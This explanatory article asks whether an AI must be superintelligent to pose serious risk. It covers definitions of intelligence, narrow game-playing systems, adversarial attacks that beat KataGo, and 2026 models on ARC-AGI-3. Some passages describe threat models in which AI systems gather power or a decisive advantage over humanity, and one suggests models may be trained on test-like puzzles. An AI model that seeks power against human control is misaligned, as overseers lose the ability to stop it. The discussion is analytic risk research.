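# Does an AI have to be superintelligent to pose serious risk?

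## What do "superintelligent", "general" and "narrow" mean, and what is in dispute?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would far outdo the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Much writing on catastrophic AI risk starts with such a system. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, observed that people loosely take the word to mean a general intelligence vastly greater than a human's, "and therefore disproportionately powerful". Other worries concern less capable systems, such as a program that beats every expert at one dangerous task, or an AI with the abilities of an ordinary professional that its owner can speed up and copy ten thousand times. If these systems can do grave harm, it would be a mistake to delay precautions until superintelligence is near, but if they can't, much of the present concern about AI is misplaced.

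Part of the disagreement is verbal, because writers use the key words in different senses.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to making wise decisions and doing original science. It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, he did not regard them as intellects, and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

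*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group across many general domains, and it does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans and can do intellectual tasks that they in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. To show how speed differs from numbers, the guide uses the example of searching for one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. Bostrom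 thought that each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks.

The terms "speed superintelligence" and "collective superintelligence" broaden the word's meaning. A human-like mind that runs a million times faster than ours counts as a speed superintelligence even if it never has a thought that a person could not have had. Someone who thinks only a superintelligence is dangerous and someone who fears fast human-level AI might therefore agree about every fact and differ only in vocabulary. It is clearer to use "superintelligence" alone for the 1998 sense and add "speed" or "collective" when the individual mind is ordinary. The line is still a little blurred, since a fast enough ordinary mind would beat the best human in most fields if both had the same deadline.

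### General intelligence, in words and in a formula

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and distilled them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, for them, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations together with a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. Chess fits this description, and so does a puzzle or a job. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

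$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat purely as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose workings a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward for agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.

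$K(\mu)$ measures the environment's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

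Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores low in this calculation. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess takes a fair number of bits to describe and so contributes little to the sum. Deep Blue earns almost nothing elsewhere because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a toy learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, then picks the action that looks best nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. This learner scores higher because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter also point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until humans reworked it.

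The formula's inventors admit that nobody can compute $K$, only approximate it, so the measure works as a definition but not as a test to run on a real system. A limitation more relevant to risk is that the formula weights environments by how simple they are, regardless of what is at stake in them. An agent could score near the bottom of the scale and still excel in the one environment where people get hurt, so a low score for general intelligence is not evidence of safety.

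A narrow system is one built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. The classic example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Narrow systems typically lack generalisation, the ability to perform well on cases that differ from those in their training.

"Human-level AI" needs a definition too, because the more common term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, has no agreed threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs in 2025 at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a much higher threshold, requiring systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Here, a human-level AI is one that can do roughly any intellectual task that a capable human can do at a computer, but no better. Probably no real machine will fit this definition exactly,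 since AI systems match people at some tasks long before others. It is still useful as a test case because, if the AI's ability is fixed at the human level, any extra danger must come from the hardware and from how the system works.

### Performance and generality are separate

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems in a table with two axes, performance and generality, rather than on a single scale from narrow programs to superintelligence. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches that standard.

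On the performance scale of Morris and colleagues, the lowest level for any AI is level 1, "Emerging", which is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Level 2, "Competent", requires at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. Levels 3 and 4, "Expert" and "Exceptional", require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and level 5, "Superhuman", means better than everyone. A general system's level depends on its performance on most cognitive tasks, so it may be superhuman at a few and still rate low overall. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue as level 4 narrow AI and Stockfish, a stronger modern chess engine, as level 5. They rate ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as level 1 general AI.

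| System | Generality | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Narrow | Level 5 |
| Typical adult | General | Around level 2 at everyday tasks, level 1 at skills never learned |
| Frontier model of 2026 | General | Uneven across tasks; overall level unsettled |
| Superintelligence | General | Level 5 |

The chess engine and the superintelligence share a performance level and have almost nothing else in common. The typical adult, whom the engine would crush at chess, is far ahead of it in generality. (The adult's place in the table is an inference from the definitions. Because the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, most of us are unskilled humans at most professions.)

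A current frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems available, clearly belongs in the general column. Its row is harder to determine. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks count and what share of them a system has to pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, says that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

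Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scheme's columns for treating generality as binary, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), offers graded levels of generality instead. The criticism has merit, because a system that is excellent at chemistry, programming and persuasion but poor at everything else is neither general nor narrow in the way a chess engine is. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter for safety, and their example of a bad order is acquiring strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

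### Intelligence and optimisation power

Both axes describe a system's mental abilities, which only partly determine what it can do in the world. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) uses the term "optimisation power" for an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals. Intelligence contributes to that ability, as do allies, resources and the means of getting more of them.

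Suppose a bank runs an AI bookkeeping assistant that can only read the ledgers. An administrator then gives the same program authority to move money and rent servers. It would score the same on any intelligence test as before, but it can now do much more good or harm. A politician who wins an election similarly gains power without becoming more intelligent.

The distinction matters because Sotala states the central danger in terms of the second quantity, optimisation power. Digital minds with goals very different from humanity's might, as a group, end up with more of it than humanity has. No single mind would have to be a genius for this to happen. Superintelligence would be one way to reach that point, and the "therefore" in the loose usage that Sotala described in 2010 relies on this step without arguing for it.

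Someone who thinks only a superintelligent AI could pose serious risk can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. Most resources belong to people who want to keep them, and who can revoke a permission once they notice how a machine is using it. Perhaps only an agent far cleverer than its opponents could gather enough power despite their resistance. Definitions can't settle this, because it is a factual question about what less intelligent systems could acquire.

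Discussing a mind that runs on a computer requires four more terms. Its substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or computer chips. Its architecture is how it is organised and how it learns, whatever the material. The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy them exactly. An instance is one running copy of a model.

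Substrate and architecture can vary independently. An upload, Sotala's term for a hypothetical human mind moved into software, would have a computer's substrate and a brain's architecture. It could gain from speed and copying while still thinking in a recognisably human way. Bostrom lists both among the advantages of digital minds, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala argued in 2010 that people model other minds by analogy with their own, and that an AI with an unfamiliar architecture could be difficult or impossible for them to model intuitively.

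### The claim in dispute

"An AI must be superintelligent to pose serious risk" is a claim of necessity. It differs from the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous, which both sides can accept. One credible route from a lesser system to serious harm is enough to refute the necessity claim, so its defenders have to show that every such route fails. A route is credible if each step is within the system's abilities and still works when people try to stop it. A story in which everything happens to go wrong at once refutes only a claim of strict logical necessity, which hardly anyone makes.

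The answer may also depend on how severe the harm is, which can be divided into three levels. Serious risk means major harm that society withstands, such as an attack that shuts a country's hospitals for a month. Catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a pandemic that kills a large part of the world's population. Existential risk means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Writers on existential risk have specific terms for the capability involved, including "prepotent AI", a system that could transform the world as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop, and "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world completely.

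Three candidate systems crossed with three severities make nine questions:

| Could it cause harm that is... | Serious? | Catastrophic? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | Open | Open | Open |
| Human-level AI on machine hardware | Open | Open | Open |
| Superintelligence | Open | Open | Open |

For each column, the necessity claim is false if a system in either of the first two rows could cause that level of harm. A narrow system that could cause a serious disaster would refute the claim for serious harm but not for extinction. A system in those rows that could cause extinction would refute it for both, since it could presumably cause a lesser disaster too.

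Within each cell, harm can come from a person using the system or from the system pursuing a goal of its own. Morris and colleagues expect risks from all narrow systems, and from general ones below the "Expert" level, to stem more from human actions. They think many existential concerns are most likely to emerge at the "Exceptional" and superhuman levels of general AI. Someone could therefore accept that lesser systems are dangerous when people misuse them and still hold that only a superintelligence could take control by itself. But the "Exceptional" level, where Morris and colleagues' concern begins, starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is short of superintelligence. They also treat autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a human in charge, as something designers and users choose within the limits of the system's capability, so two copies of the same model can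 pose quite different risks.

A weaker claim is that superintelligence is the threshold that matters most, because the probability or scale of harm jumps there. This claim could be true even if the necessity claim fails in every column. Testing it means comparing the bottom row with the two above it, and a single counterexample would not refute it.

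## How can a program beat every human at one task and fail outside it?

A program can be better than every human at one task and useless at another that looks almost the same to us. This seems odd because human skill doesn't work like that. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could have been used to learn many other skills. We can therefore safely infer that a person who is strong at chess has a capable mind.

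The same inference fails for a machine, which can acquire the skill in a different way. Its builders pick a goal that a computer can score automatically, such as winning at chess, in a closed world with fixed rules. The computer then searches or practises on a scale that no human could match, and the builders or a training procedure keep whatever raises the score. Knowing other games doesn't raise it, and neither does understanding chess well enough to adapt to new rules, so the program ends up with neither ability unless the winning method happens to provide it.

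### Deep Blue: search and hand-built knowledge

Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, owed its strength mostly to search. It examined 200 million positions a second, compared with Kasparov's two, according to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001).

A chess engine of this kind looks ahead through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and gives the position a score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works in Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, and notes that Deep Blue had a very similar design. Human experts choose the features of a position that matter, such as each side's remaining pieces, king safety and pawn structure.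 Engineers give each feature a weight, partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning, and the score is the weighted sum. The engine then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always replies as well as possible, skipping any branch that provably can't change the choice.

Every part of this design is specific to chess. A faster chip lets the engine look further ahead in chess, and a better weight for pawn structure doesn't help with any other problem. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a program would need much more than this to become a chess champion. Chollet quotes Allen Newell, a pioneer of both psychology and computer science, who listed planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning among the things that chess involves. Humans do use these abilities when they play, but Deep Blue's engineers built a program that could win without them. By Chollet's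 account, their success taught researchers little, if anything, about human thought.

### AlphaZero: a general method that produces narrow players

If Deep Blue was narrow because its chess knowledge was written by hand, a program that learns for itself might be less narrow. Researchers had a reason to build one for Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and to capture enemy stones by enclosing them completely. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, no scientist managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that researchers gave early versions 100,000 games by top amateurs to imitate, then had the program play against itself.

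AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, started with only the rules and random moves. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and after 36 hours it was already better than the version that beat Lee. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000.

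Later in 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, under the name AlphaZero. At its centre is a neural network that takes a board position and returns two things. One is $\mathbf{p}$, a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The other is $v$, a prediction of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats a loop:

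1. Before each move of a practice game, the program runs a tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The number of times it explored each move gives a new and usually better list of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
2. The program chooses a move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and it plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the actual result, $z$.
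3. A training step adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, so that $v$ comes closer to $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ comes closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The improved network guides the next search.

Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third is a standard penalty on large parameters, with $c$ setting its strength. The first two terms depend only on the game being played, and the third pulls towards zero any parameter that doesn't help reduce them, so nothing in the formula pushes the network to learn anything else.

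The loop doesn't use human play either, so human ability doesn't limit how strong the program can become. The program always plays against itself, so its practice gets harder as fast as it improves. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI need not pause at the level of the best humans.

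Silver and colleagues timed how long AlphaZero took to overtake a leading program in each game, and then played 100-game matches with the fully trained versions:

| Game | Time to overtake a leading program | Match opponent | AlphaZero's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
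| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated practice games in parallel. But during the matches, AlphaZero searched far less than its rivals. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to a few promising moves.

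*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. That is true of its method, which used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but not of the players it trained. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters, and encoded the board and moves according to that game's rules. For example, shogi lets players put captured pieces back on the board, but a network built for chess has no output for such a move. The AlphaZero that beat Stockfish was therefore about as narrow as Deep Blue, even though nobody had taught it any chess strategy.

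### When the task changes slightly

Chess and Go are very different games, so perhaps nobody should expect skill at one to carry over to the other. A fairer test would change a task so little that a human player barely has to adjust. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) ran such a test in *Schema Networks* with Breakout, an Atari video game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks.

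They trained A3C, at the time a leading method for learning by trial and reward, on 200,000 frames of the standard game. They then had it play altered versions with no further training. In the mildest alteration the paddle sat a few pixels higher. Other versions put a barrier in the middle of the screen, replaced the wall with a group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit, or removed the bricks and launched three balls that the player had to keep in the air. Some A3C agents received only the screen image. Others also received labels that marked shapes and the parts of the paddle. For comparison, Kansky and colleagues tested their own method, Schema Networks, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses them to plan. The average scores were as follows:

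| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.33 |
| Paddle slightly higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Barrier in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A3C probably failed because the paddle never changed height during training. An agent could score well by linking pixel patterns directly to joystick movements, and the reward did not encourage it to represent the paddle as an object that stops balls wherever it is. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned that its actions control the paddle and that the paddle controls the ball.

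They also tested whether agents had learned what caused a reward. In this version, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one, and the colours appeared in random places during training. For the test, the researchers put all the good bricks on one half of the screen and all the bad ones on the other. A3C showed no preference for the good half, although colour alone decided the reward.

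The experiment has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues gave no A3C score for the standard game, so the size of the drop is unknown, and an agent that had learned the original game badly would do badly on the variations too. A3C's scores also varied widely, averaging 0.60 with the raised paddle, with a standard deviation of about 20. All the researchers worked at Vicarious, the company that had developed the competing method. However, they reported the average of A3C's best two training runs out of five, which favors A3C, and the Schema Networks scores show that the altered games were playable. The result is decent evidence that one prominent method of 2017 transferred poorly, but weak evidence of how poorly.

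Chollet gives the larger example of OpenAI's program Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

### Gaps inside the task

Those players beat Five at the game it had practised, so poor transfer to a new game can't explain their success. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for the same sort of weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo is trained in much the same way as AlphaZero.

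Researchers built a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights and could make only legal moves during games. It trained by playing against KataGo rather than itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones.

The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training used. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary against the repaired program. The new adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of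 winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 steps of search ("visits") per move, KataGo was much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary was a very weak Go player, and amateurs beat it.

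A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The researchers changed the task in the Breakout experiment, whereas KataGo faced the same rules, board and goal as in training, and only the positions were unusual. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, and self-play covers only those that two copies of the same strong player steer towards. Two such copies rarely build and attack these rings, so KataGo got little practice at judging them. In effect, a program's "fixed set of situations" is the set it encounters in training, which may be much smaller than the set the rules allow.

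#### Attempts to close the gap

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. Soon the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own programme of practice on ring positions, which had more than doubled in the meantime. The second was an arms race in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the design of the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a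 Go player with a different design, a vision transformer, and estimated that it reached the level of top humans. The table gives the best ring attack on each program at the search level shown, including Wang and colleagues' earlier results:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
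| KataGo with ring practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer player | 65,536 | 78% |

Since the transformer lost as well, the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that trains against a single opponent with its own strength and way of choosing moves may leave whole regions of the game unexplored. They also found an unrelated fault. One attacker set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

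The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any particular attack, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Learning to handle some rings did little to help KataGo against rings of another size or with different stones inside, though the evidence doesn't show that such gaps are permanent. Human players hardly notice these differences between rings, and one can easily tell a novice how to defend against the whole family of attacks.

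Gaps of this kind may be poor protection against dangerous narrow systems because they can be hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it as a practice partner. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness until they trained a program to find it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's account of intelligence explains why both kinds of failure are unsurprising. He distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for, and he counts only the second as intelligence. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a task without making it intelligent in this sense, either by building in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited practice, as with AlphaZero.

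His simplest illustration is a lookup table that stores game situations, each with a good response. When a new situation comes up, the table uses the response for the most similar stored one. With a dense enough set of examples, it would play any video game well. Adding more examples would make it play better but would not improve its ability to deal with novelty.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility has none, because no position can be new to it. "Local" generalisation handles new cases of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs of cats after training on many others. "Broad" generalisation handles surprises across a whole area of activity, and his example is a robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee. "Extreme" generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract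 features with past ones, and in 2019 he thought only humans and perhaps some other animals had it. He put the deep learning systems of that time at the local level. Such a system has had few or no training examples close to a raised paddle or an unfamiliar ring, so it responds as it would to a familiar case.

Others dispute the definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to how Chollet applies the definition. His ARC-AGI tests consist of abstract puzzles, and a high score might reflect an aptitude for that kind of puzzle. The argument here depends only on the difference between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones, which neither criticism disputes. Chollet himself allows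 that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to do a particular task.

A more basic objection is that humans are specialised too. Chollet agrees and gives examples. We struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in our heads or to plan more than a few years ahead. We are good at packing shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and helpless in four. People can trace a nearly optimal shortest route through scattered points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very crude rule, which is to always go to the farthest point next. As with A3C on Breakout, a small change to a familiar task ruins people's performance, which had looked like general competence at finding routes.

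Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, relative to some range of tasks. He compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and would fail at once on Venus or in the open ocean, but they can also climb Everest and play basketball. Human minds can likewise learn linear algebra and the piano, neither of which shaped their evolution. AlphaZero's chess network could only play chess. Human minds are specialised too, but their range includes running companies, laboratories and armies, and skill at those tasks gives people control over the world.

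## Do the general-purpose models of 2026 still show this gap?

Each of AlphaZero's networks was trained on a single game. The models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are trained on a large part of what people have written, and each can write software, answer legal questions and discuss chemistry. This broader training could close the gap between skill and generalisation, or only hide it by giving the models practice at almost everything.

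### Broad text first, then checkable problems

Developers train such a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network reads text and tries to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network with parameters $\theta$ assigned to that token, given the tokens before it. The total is small when the network assigned high probabilities to the tokens that came next.

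AlphaZero's training objective covered only one game. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in many kinds of text, including proofs, recipes and comments on chess matches. A pattern that helps with many kinds of text reduces the total prediction error more than one that helps with a single kind, so training favours widely applicable knowledge, such as arithmetic or what people usually mean by a request.

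The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. AlphaZero learned in a similar way, but it started from random parameters, while this stage starts from a network that already contains a great deal of knowledge. The method depends on the checker, and it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify solutions. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), developers find it harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the result takes a long time to show, as with deciding what to research next.

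The two stages explain why one system ends up with uneven skills. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, argued that current reasoning models can automate work in any field if they learned enough about it in pretraining and get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, finds this strange because human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field. That overstates the contrast, since a person who knows no chemistry also reasons badly about chemistry, but people do cope with problems where nobody can give them exact feedback.

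Scores from November 2026 show the unevenness. The Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, listed results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, and for the leading models of OpenAI and Google:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
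|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Controlling a simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 29.8% | Not given |

Percentages from different tests aren't comparable, but differences between models on the same test are informative. Claude leads Astra by about 4 points in programming and by 35 in robot control. If a single general ability produced all these scores, the lead would probably vary less.

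The robot score is also evidence of transfer. Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, scored 27.6%, and Anthropic claims that the improvement extends to robot tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These are a company's claims about its own product, though no game-playing program could have attempted either job.

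### Learning an unfamiliar game

Kansky and colleagues had shown that raising a paddle by a few pixels could defeat a game-playing agent. ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test of the same kind, because the player faces a completely new game. The ARC Prize Foundation's in-house studio designed 135 small games, each unlike the others and unlike existing video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

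Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. The often-quoted statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that each person solves them all.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For one level, it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

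where $h$ is the number of moves that a typical successful human made and $a$ is the number that the AI made. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish the level gets nothing. Later levels count for more in a game's total. Counting moves penalises blind trial and error, so the test comes close to measuring intelligence in Chollet's sense.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Scores rose quickly after that:

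| Model, 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explained that Astra has two scores because it was tested with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its chosen move to the game. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. Between moves, it keeps only the visible notes the model chose to write and discards the model's hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps that hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit in the model's working memory. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best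 result on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had pressed for this change. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished only the first level of one game in the official set-up, completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that settings specific to one provider would make comparisons unfair. Both positions are reasonable. March's 0.50% should be compared with the 62.7%. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% exaggerates the improvement in the model, and TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made that comparison. But the 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use, because customers won't discard its reasoning after every step, just as human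 players don't forget theirs between moves.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It wrote a compact notation for the objects in each game and the rules that seemed to govern them, then used it to plan. A3C never learned that its paddle stops the ball, but Astra inferred equivalent facts about dozens of games it had never seen.

#### Could this still be practice?

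Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions that pass a check. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. The foundation once gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning used the correct colours.

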